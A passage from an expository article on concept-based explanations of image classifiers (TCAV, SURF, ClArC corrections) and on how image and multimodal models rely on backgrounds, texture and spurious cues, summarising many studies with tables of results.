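In the clearest example of a misleading top score, TCAV gave colour 1.0, the highest possible, even though the network had learned to ignore colour. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused this error. If the green example pictures mostly showed vertical bars, the "green" vector would point partly towards "vertical", just as a "jersey" vector would point partly towards "ball" if the jersey pictures also showed balls. When the researchers trained a network on data with balanced colours, TCAV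 correctly found that colour was unimportant.

A small effect of colour on the logit, not enough to change the prediction, could also have contributed. Either way, the result qualifies the low rate of false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. Their normal networks were presumably trained on pictures without the planted artefacts, so no correlation could contaminate the concept vector. False alarms are more likely when a concept and a class appear together in the pictures, which is also when analysts most want to use the method.

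### Editing pictures and reviews

The causal concept effect is easy to define but hard to measure in photographs. Measuring the effect of jerseys on "basketball" would require replacing each jersey with, say, a plain T-shirt while keeping the player, the light and the ball the same. For a classifier of doctors, Goyal and colleagues write, the ideal edit would replace every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. Some concepts can't change alone because they exclude each other.

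When direct edits aren't possible, Goyal and colleagues use a generative model that draws pictures from concept labels. They generate pairs of pictures whose settings differ only in the concept, and compare the classifier's outputs. But the generative model is trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier, so it can learn the same correlations. If jerseys and balls usually appear together, it may draw a ball whenever it draws a jersey. Goyal and colleagues say this approach reduces the confusion between concepts but probably doesn't remove it.

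Text is easier to edit than images. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used edited restaurant reviews to test several concept-based methods, including TCAV. Online workers rewrote each review so that only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed, which turned 2,299 reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. The true effect of an edit is the difference between the star ratings that a classifier predicts for the original and the edited review.

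For one language model, changing the opinion from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by these amounts on average:

| Concept | Change in predicted stars |
|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 |
| Service | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.75 |

This ranks concepts by intervention, and the size of each gap has a clear meaning. Abraham and colleagues then checked how well the explanation methods predicted the effect of individual edits. A simple baseline did better than TCAV and most of the other methods. It found a different review with the desired combination of opinions and took the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews as its prediction.

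The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV, which received no information about whether an edit made an opinion positive or removed it. The researchers also used TCAV's sensitivities for single texts rather than the share of sensitivities that were positive, and results for reviews may not carry over to photographs. But the test shows that a sensitivity can be a poor estimate of how a realistic change would affect the classifier's output.

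### Do the concepts add up to the output?

Another way to check an explanation is to see whether it contains enough information to reproduce the network's output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja did this for seven methods that discover concepts automatically. They argue against tests that delete concepts, such as the one in the original ACE study, because covering part of an image with grey may not remove the concept completely. It also creates an image unlike those the network was trained on, so a drop in accuracy may have little to do with the concept.

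Their own measure, called SURF, uses only the information in the explanation. For each class i, it multiplies how strongly each concept is present by that concept's importance, and adds up the results:

ŷ_i = α_i1 c_i1 + α_i2 c_i2 + … + α_iK c_iK

Here c_ik is the strength of concept k in the picture and α_ik is its importance for class i. The sum ŷ_i should match the network's logit. Kumar and Ahuja convert both sets of logits into probabilities and compute the error as half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the error is ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible one.

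They first checked the measure on explanations of known quality. An explanation built from the network's own final weights had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 when the directions were correct but the importances were random, and to 0.883 when both were random. Two older measures failed this check. One of them didn't use the importances, so it gave a perfect score to the explanation with correct directions and random importances.

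Kumar and Ahuja then tested the seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top label as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

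The best method was a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions that are rarely active together, but even it made substantial errors. CRAFT's error was close to that of a completely random explanation, although its top label was right nine times out of ten. This can happen if the explanation gives all 101 classes almost the same probability, with the right one only slightly ahead. The explanation with random importances also gave the right label 97.5% of the time. An explanation can therefore lead to the correct label while being badly wrong about how much each concept matters.

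Most of the methods find the concepts for a class only in pictures of that class, so they do poorly when SURF applies those concepts to pictures of other classes. This error may not matter to someone who only wants to know what supports "basketball" in basketball photographs. But it matters to an analyst who wants to know why the network chose basketball over volleyball, because that depends on both logits.

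Kumar and Ahuja didn't test TCAV or ACE, and their measure works only at the network's final layer. TCAV scores couldn't serve as the importances in their sum without further information, because they ignore the size of an effect. A low error also wouldn't show whether the classifier relies on a concept. A direction that mixes jerseys with balls can help reproduce the logit exactly, but we still wouldn't know how the network would respond to a photograph with the jersey edited out.

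## Can a spurious concept be removed from the classifier along its vector?

An analyst can also use a CAV to change a classifier. If the CAV represents jerseys, suppressing that direction in the activations may correct a classifier that depends too much on jerseys. This also tests the explanation, because if the classifier does rely on jerseys, the analyst can predict which errors should change.

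If jerseys rank first for "basketball" because the network relies on them, suppressing the jersey direction should make the network less likely to label volleyball players "basketball". It should hardly affect the labels for basketball photographs without jerseys. If the network ignores jerseys and the vector is clean, the labels for both kinds of photographs should change little. The analyst should also suppress random directions for comparison, since any change to a layer can make the classifier less accurate.

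### Projecting the direction out

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a family of such corrections called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) Anders and colleagues introduced the first two versions in 2022. One of them, Projective ClArC or P-ClArC, adds a step after the chosen layer that replaces a picture's activations a with

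a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here v is the CAV, with length 1, and z is the average activation for pictures without the concept. The formula replaces the part of a that lies along v with the corresponding part of z. Every picture then has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that value to tell pictures apart.

Suppose again that a layer has one activation for jerseys and one for balls, and that basketball pictures without jerseys average (0, 3), which serves as z. The table compares the correct jersey vector, (1, 0), with the contaminated one from earlier, (0.8, 0.6), which came from jersey pictures that all showed a ball:

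| Picture | Original activations | Corrected with (1, 0) | Corrected with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey and ball | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (1.44, 1.08) |
| Ball only | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Jersey only | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.88, −0.84) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.44, 1.08) |

The correct vector removes the jersey and leaves the ball unchanged. The contaminated vector removes almost two-thirds of the ball from a match photograph and leaves more than a third of the jersey. The match photograph then has the same activations as a picture with neither object, such as one of a dog, so later layers would produce the same output for both.

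Projecting out a concept vector affects every class, so it can do harm even when the vector is correct. Removing the jersey direction, for example, would take away the network's best evidence for ImageNet's "jersey" class.

After the projection, the later layers may need retraining if the concept appears in several classes. They may not if it appears in only one, as a watermark might, because the network already has to recognise the other classes without the watermark, and the projection makes every picture resemble those without one. The earlier layers must stay fixed during any retraining, or the network could learn to represent the concept in a new direction that the projection doesn't affect.

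The other version from 2022, Augmentative ClArC, sets z to the average of the pictures with the concept, so every picture seems to contain the concept. Without retraining, the network would tend to assign all the pictures to the class it associates with the concept.

### Penalising the gradient

In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues introduced Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, which leaves the activations as they are and retrains the network with a different loss:

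L = L_CE + λ(∇[m · h(a)] · v)²

L_CE is the usual loss for wrong labels, h(a) is the list of logits, m holds a weight for each class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If m is 1 for "basketball" and 0 for all other classes, the expression in parentheses is the conceptual sensitivity from TCAV. Training then pushes that class's sensitivity to jerseys towards zero and need not affect the class "jersey". Setting m to 1 for "basketball" and −1 for "volleyball" would penalise using jerseys to choose between the two sports, but not using them to tell both sports from dogs.

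A misaligned vector is a problem here too. With the vector (0.8, 0.6), the penalty is zero only if 0.8 times the jersey's part of the gradient plus 0.6 times the ball's part is zero. If the ball's part stays at 1, the jersey's part must be −0.75 to bring the penalty to zero, which makes jerseys count against "basketball". Otherwise, some penalty remains or the network uses the ball less.

A TCAV score for the same vector is a poor check on the correction, because the retraining pushed the classifier's sensitivity to that vector towards zero. Accuracy on pictures with and without the concept is more informative.

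### Why the pictures should come from one class

To correct a classifier, Delzer and Bender take the pictures with and without the concept from the same class. Otherwise, the vector can include the features that define the class as well as the spurious concept.

The contaminated vector in the example came from comparing basketball pictures that include jerseys, (4, 3), with random pictures, (0, 0). Subtracting the average for basketball pictures without jerseys, (0, 3), from the average for those with jerseys gives (4, 0), which points only towards jerseys. The ball cancels out because it appears in both sets.

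This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If the basketball pictures without jerseys come mostly from playgrounds, the vector may also include the difference between asphalt and a wooden floor. Pictures without jerseys are also scarce, about 40 in 1,000 basketball photographs at the rate Ghorbani and colleagues counted. If a concept appears in every picture of one class and in no pictures of the others, this comparison is impossible.

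### Timestamps and bright X-rays

Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC to test whether the type of vector matters for a correction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. In a collection of 12,611 hand X-rays, which the networks sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the pictures in one group. They then measured accuracy on test pictures without the artefact and on test pictures that all had it. In this table, the first figure in each pair is the accuracy without the artefact and the second is the accuracy with it:

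| Pictures and network | Uncorrected | Corrected with a support vector machine's CAV | Corrected with a pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, VGG16 | 78% / 50% | 69% / 70% | 78% / 75% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 77% / 48% | 77% / 55% | 78% / 59% |
| X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 79% / 46% | 77% / 75% | 77% / 75% |
| X-rays, vision transformer | 73% / 38% | 73% / 48% | 74% / 61% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 82% / 28% | 81% / 36% | 80% / 69% |
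| Skin, ResNet-50 | 85% / 51% | 85% / 68% | 84% / 71% |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 87% / 55% | 85% / 65% | 85% / 72% |
| Skin, vision transformer | 88% / 67% | 87% / 61% | 88% / 73% |

On pictures with the artefact, pattern-CAVs, which subtract average activations, did at least as well as the classifier-CAVs in every row. The difference was largest for VGG16 on skin lesions, where correcting the model with a pattern-CAV raised its accuracy on pictures with a timestamp from 28% to 69% and lowered its accuracy on pictures without one by only two percentage points. However, planted artefacts give pattern-CAVs an advantage, as they did in the earlier test of the vectors' directions.

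Correcting VGG16 with a classifier-CAV lowered its accuracy on ordinary X-rays by nine points, while correcting it with the pattern-CAV did not lower it. One would expect this if the classifier-CAV pointed partly towards something useful for judging bone age.

The results also show that correction can understate how much a classifier relies on a concept. VGG16 clearly relied on the timestamp, since adding one to every picture cut its accuracy by 54 points, yet correcting with the classifier-CAV recovered only eight of those points. An analyst who had only that vector might have concluded that the timestamp hardly mattered. A correction that changes the errors as predicted is good evidence of reliance, but a failed one may just mean that the vector represents the concept poorly.

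Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks for a real artefact, the band-aids in some skin photographs. Pasting band-aids onto clean test pictures lowered the accuracy of the uncorrected networks by only 5 to 8 points, so there was less to correct than with the planted artefacts. Correction with a pattern-CAV raised accuracy on these pictures by 4 points for VGG16, 1 point for ResNet-50 and none for the other two networks. A pasted band-aid may also hide part of the lesion, which no correction could undo.

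The outcome depends on more than the type of vector. In Pahde and colleagues' paper, a classifier-CAV raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 on bright X-rays from 46% to 50% in the earlier version and to 75% in the published version. The difference between versions probably comes from choices such as the layer and the strength of the penalty, and it is larger than most of the differences between the two types of vector in the table.

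### A test with very few examples

Adding a timestamp is easy, so researchers who plant one can make as many examples as they like. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison under harder conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on five collections, each with two classes and a misleading cue:

| Collection | What the network should recognise | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
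| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Every collection except Follicles had two versions of 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the pictures of both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matched in 98% of the pictures of one class and half of the pictures of the other. The rarest combinations of class and cue had eight pictures for training and two for validation, which is used to choose a method's settings.

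Delzer and Bender compared the two ClArC methods with three others. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each combination. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the combinations on which the network performs worst.

The third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits training pictures until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. For example, if fading the jerseys in a basketball photograph changed the prediction, the faded version would become a new training picture for "basketball".

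This table gives the uncorrected network's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, and the number of percentage points by which each method changed it. The methods that need labels for the cue received the correct ones:

| Collection | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
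| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
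| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD gained the most, about 19 points on average, followed by RR-ClArC with 14, P-ClArC with 11, Group DRO with 7 and DFR with 4. But Bender is one of the inventors of CFKD, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced pictures, which the other methods did not have. DFR works best with pictures that the network hasn't seen, but here it usually had only 32 pictures, all from the original training set. Most of the networks already labelled these almost perfectly.

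RR-ClArC often gained more than P-ClArC, but small changes to its settings could produce very different results. P-ClArC was more reliable and improved the average in all nine cases. Neither method helped much with the blond classifier, where the cue was gender, perhaps because a single direction from a few pictures can't capture gender, which shows in hair, make-up and the shape of the face.

Both methods require labels showing which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain these labels by grouping similar heat maps, which gave usable results in only five of the nine cases. With these labels, P-ClArC still improved accuracy in all five. RR-ClArC's accuracy on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than with no correction.

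Choosing the settings was just as difficult. When a combination has only two validation pictures, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor correction can look perfect by luck. Even for Follicles, which had more pictures, the classifier-CAV chosen for P-ClArC on the validation results reached 76.6% on the test pictures, while a pattern-CAV at the same layer would have reached 81.1%. The best layer was also hard to predict. For the blond classifier, it was layer 4 in the symmetric version and layer 6 in the asymmetric one.

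### What a correction would do to jerseys

Removing a spurious concept can make a classifier less accurate on images without it, even when the concept is irrelevant to the diagnosis, as a timestamp on a picture of a skin lesion is. A perfect correction would avoid this loss. In the earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues corrected a ResNet-18 with a pattern-CAV. Its accuracy on skin pictures with a timestamp rose from 54% to 73%, but its accuracy on pictures without one fell from 84% to 76%. At these rates, the correction raises overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of future pictures have a timestamp.

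Jerseys are different because they are often legitimate evidence. In a photograph where a hand hides the ball, they may be one of the best clues that the sport is basketball. Removing the jersey concept would therefore discard useful evidence, even with a perfect vector.

The earlier worked example, with a classifier that detects only jerseys and balls, gives an idea of the cost. Projecting the jerseys out makes every picture look as if it had none. A ball alone gives a probability of only 0.0014, so without retraining, the classifier would never answer "basketball". The augmentative version makes every picture look as if it had a jersey, and a ball is then enough for a probability of 0.77. With the same invented rates as before, the results for that version are:

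| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Playground basketball pictures found, out of 100 | 14 | 70 |
| Ordinary basketball pictures found, out of 100 | 67 | 70 |
| Other ordinary pictures wrongly accepted, out of 99,900 | 20 | 1,998 |

The corrected classifier finds five times as many playground pictures, but in an ordinary collection it also accepts a hundred times as many wrong ones, because it now accepts oranges and other balls even without a jersey beside them. A real network can also use other evidence, such as hoops and the texture of the ball, so the correction would probably do less harm.

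For jerseys, a partial correction may make more sense than a complete one. With a small λ, RR-ClArC can reduce the classifier's sensitivity to jerseys without eliminating it. To choose λ, an analyst would need test pictures of balls without players, ordinary match photographs, and a rough estimate of how often each kind will appear in use.

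## Do high-ranking contextual concepts show that image classifiers reason shallowly?

A network that recognises basketball mainly by the jerseys seems to reason shallowly, but "shallow" can mean two things. It can mean using an object's surroundings as evidence for the object, such as water for a duck, or adding up small pieces of a picture without regard to their arrangement, so that a jumble of ears, eyes and fur counts as a cat.

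A classifier can use context without ignoring spatial arrangement, or ignore arrangement without using context. If it recognises basketball from ten players spread out around a hoop, it uses the ball's surroundings and depends on how they are arranged. If it recognises a cat from separate patches of ear and fur, it ignores how they are arranged but looks only at the animal.

The results from ACE, the method that produced the jersey ranking, bear on different meanings of "shallow". The high rank of jerseys is evidence about whether the network relies on an object's surroundings. The network also often labelled stitched pictures correctly even though their pieces were scattered at random, which is evidence about whether it relies on how parts are arranged. Ghorbani and colleagues link this result to earlier findings about local patches and texture. The ranking of a carousel's lights above its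 seats is evidence about neither, because both are parts of the object and the ranking ignores where they are.

Researchers have also studied both questions by changing the pictures directly, without concept vectors.

### Changing the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They cut the objects out of the test pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges that could confuse a network by themselves, so they compared two kinds of pasted picture:

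background gap = accuracy with backgrounds from the same class − accuracy with backgrounds from random classes

A dog on another dog's lawn and a dog on a coral reef both have rough edges, but only the reef points to the wrong class. For two versions of ResNet-50, the results were:

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
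| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11% accuracy. Across all the networks Xiao and colleagues tried, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on only the nine classes. They couldn't fully explain why training on all of ImageNet gave a smaller gap. Using finer classes reduced the gap only slightly, and using more pictures hardly reduced it.

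The table also shows why the control matters. The network trained on all of ImageNet lost about 20 points when the original backgrounds were replaced with random ones, but it also lost 14 points when the new backgrounds came from the right class. Attributing the whole 20-point drop to reliance on the background would overestimate that reliance by a factor of three.

Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading backgrounds. They also report that about 35% of pictures require their background, because the network was right about the original picture but wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. Fewer pictures may actually need their background, because a random background can mislead the network and the pasting does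 some damage too.

More accurate networks were better at labelling pictures from the background alone, but their background gap tended to be smaller, meaning that they were harder to mislead with backgrounds.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the test with newer networks and with backgrounds that ranged from similar to very different. They painted the object out of 1,137 ImageNet pictures and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure how far an object's class i is from the background's original class j, they used the weights w that a network's last layer assigns to each class:

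distance = 1 − (w_i · w_j) / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖)

They put these distances on a common scale and averaged them over ten networks. On this measure, a hen is close to other birds and far from a television.

Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 networks tested, which included convolutional networks (the family of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), vision transformers and CLIP. It was 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar backgrounds than on the most similar. Newer designs and training with text haven't removed the effect.

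The classifiers still relied mostly on the object. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. Given only the background, six representative networks chose the right class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one, so a background often narrows the possibilities without identifying the class.

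The distance measure comes from classifiers, which may place two classes close together partly because their photographs share backgrounds. The decline also appeared when Bersch and colleagues derived the distances from networks trained in other ways, but distances based on the meanings of words gave different curves. For some backgrounds, mostly places built or used by people, accuracy rose with distance. A basketball court is such a place, so we can't predict from the average result how much a court would mislead a network.

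Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer and found that in some of its mistakes, many individual patches still pointed to the correct object. A simple rule that used this evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although they measured the gain on the same pictures they used to develop the rule. Most of the decline came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the object. An unfamiliar background can therefore outweigh evidence that the network has found, but more often the network doesn't seem to find the object.

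### Adding up patches

To find out how far a classifier can get without any sense of arrangement, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one that has none. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that processes each small patch of a picture separately and averages the results:

logit of class k = (1/P) Σ w_k · φ(x_p)

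Here P is the number of patches, φ(x_p) is the list of numbers the network computes for patch p, and w_k holds the weights for class k. Rearranging the patches only changes the order of the terms, so the logit stays the same.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, BagNet's top five answers included the right class 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17 by 17 patches, BagNet still reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, a network from 2012.

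This shows that a classifier can label most ImageNet pictures without using the arrangement of their parts. To test whether ordinary networks work the same way, Brendel and Bethge took several of them and covered parts of a picture one at a time, then all together. If a network simply adds up evidence from each part, the effects of covering them should add up too. For example, if covering the jersey lowers the logit by 3 and covering the ball lowers it by 2, covering both should lower it by 5. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up for parts more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the effect of one part depended more on the others.

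They also scrambled pictures into textures that kept local details but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. So "adds up pieces" describes VGG-16 fairly well and later networks less well.

BagNets also show that a classifier can be shallow in one sense without being shallow in the other, because they ignore how the parts of an image are arranged but don't always rely on the surroundings. In a photograph of a deer in a forest, the evidence for "deer" came from the animal, and the forest contributed almost nothing. For "tench", a large fish, the strongest evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because many of the photographs show somebody holding up the catch.

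Adding up regions can even go together with less reliance on surroundings. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, worked on concept bottleneck models, which estimate how strongly various named concepts are present and compute the label from those estimates. Their version does this for separate regions and adds up the results:

logit of class y = Σ α_i g_i

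Here g_i is the evidence for class y in region i, and α_i is the weight of that region. The sum has no term for how the regions are arranged. On the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with misleading backgrounds, the model's accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best of the other concept bottleneck models tested. Some methods that don't use concepts can do better. But the result doesn't support the idea that a classifier must understand a whole scene to resist a misleading background.

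### Texture or shape?

A related debate concerns what networks pick up from the pieces. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks, and checked whether the answers matched the shape or the texture:

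| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every picture was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The same design can therefore learn to use shape, and the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The BagNet with the smallest patches, 9 by 9 pixels, had the right class in its top five answers for 70% of ordinary pictures but only 10% of the repainted ones. Small patches are enough for ordinary ImageNet pictures but little use when the local texture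 is uninformative.

For several years, this was the standard account of how such networks differ from people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment. The elephant skin carried colours and small shapes as well as texture. It covered the background as well as the cat, so it took up more of the picture. And people answered by clicking on icons showing outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

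They also argue that forcing a choice between two cues measures preference rather than reliance. A network might pick the elephant when the two conflict but have no trouble recognising a cat without its fur texture. So they weakened one property at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To weaken texture, they smoothed out fine detail while preserving most edges:

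| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the textures in images, but only 28% when they shuffled 36 small pieces of each image. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, the shape of parts rather than whole objects, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. CLIP came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet was very slightly closer.

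By their own measurements, the smoothing removed only about half of the texture, so a network that kept 80% of its accuracy may still have used the remaining texture. They also chose the test pictures mainly from those a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, which may make the networks look more robust than they are. Even so, the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture now looks too strong.

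The experiment doesn't rule out that networks add up small parts. Each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels wide, barely wider than a BagNet patch of 33 by 33 pixels. If a patch can start at any position, fewer than 3% of patches fit entirely inside one piece, and the rest contain a seam. Shuffling would therefore spoil nearly all the evidence a BagNet uses, even though a BagNet ignores arrangement. We would expect a large drop both from a network that adds up the shapes of small parts and from one that needs the whole outline.

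Recognising a scrambled picture is not in itself a sign of shallow processing, since people can do it too. In the nine-piece column, they kept 97% of their accuracy, presumably because one large piece is often enough to identify an animal or a car. The network that labelled ACE's scattered jerseys "basketball" may likewise have relied on a single piece.

### CLIP and chat models

Most of the networks described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Multimodal chat models, which write answers to questions about pictures, learn from far more varied material, so they might depend less on an object's surroundings.

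Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested this by asking chat models direct questions such as whether there is a fire hydrant in the picture. For each kind of object, they had GPT-4 list up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road. An object detector then found the photographs in which each thing was most and least visible. The table gives the results for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The cue is the accompanying thing that made the largest difference for each kind of object:

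| Chat model | Object found, with cue | Object found, without cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent, and when it was present they reported more objects that weren't there. Recognition dropped by 5.9 to 20.4 points across three collections.

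Choosing the strongest cue for each object makes these averages larger than they would be for a typical cue. The photographs also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or darker than one on a street. For the false answers, Hosseini and colleagues had to leave out sports balls because they often appear in COCO photographs without a label.

In another test, they deleted the parts of the input that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of pictures with weak ones, compared with 6.6% of entirely black pictures. The model does not normally receive input like this, which probably raises all three figures, but the difference between strong and weak cues remains.

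The problem seems to begin before language is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of the part of a chat model that processes the picture, and found a gap similar in size to Qwen2-VL's. Many chat models use CLIP's picture-processing part in some form. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) split the weights of CLIP's attention heads, which pass information between patches, into separate directions and matched these with words. Some directions corresponded to backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues report that weakening selected directions made CLIP less sensitive to spurious correlations.

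Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 multiple-choice questions in which a misleading cue leads to a wrong answer. One question is about the weather in an image of a person holding an umbrella in sunshine. The best of 15 chat models got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although the 15 models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues took all the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o scored 15.3%. On newly generated pictures with the same cues, the 15 models scored between 23% and 51%, so the cues mislead other models too. But the collection doesn't show that such errors are common. Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 mistakes and confirmed 124 cases, about 1%. Their checks were strict, and GPT-4o did the first round of sorting, so the true share could be much higher.

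*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) shows that familiar subjects can mislead a chat model even when it only has to count. When the researchers added a fourth stripe to a logo that normally has three, models tended to miss it. Average accuracy on such counting tasks was 17.05%, and removing the image background raised it by 21.09 points.

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest model in the SpurLens comparison. None of these tests covers the most capable chat models released since then, which may do better.

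### Shortcut or evidence?

Critics call this kind of reliance shortcut learning, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut works only on pictures that resemble the training pictures. The drops in accuracy on swapped backgrounds fit this description, as does the recognition service's failure to identify the cow on a beach.

The other view is that surroundings are genuine evidence, which people also use, and that training never required the classifier to find the object.

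There is good support for the claim that context is evidence, since models trained not to rely on it lost some performance in two studies. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, which made it about 17 points more accurate on such pictures but less accurate on the originals. Yang and colleagues trained a chat model to resist misleading cues, which raised its accuracy on new kinds of cue from 35% to 78% but lowered its overall performance by 14%.

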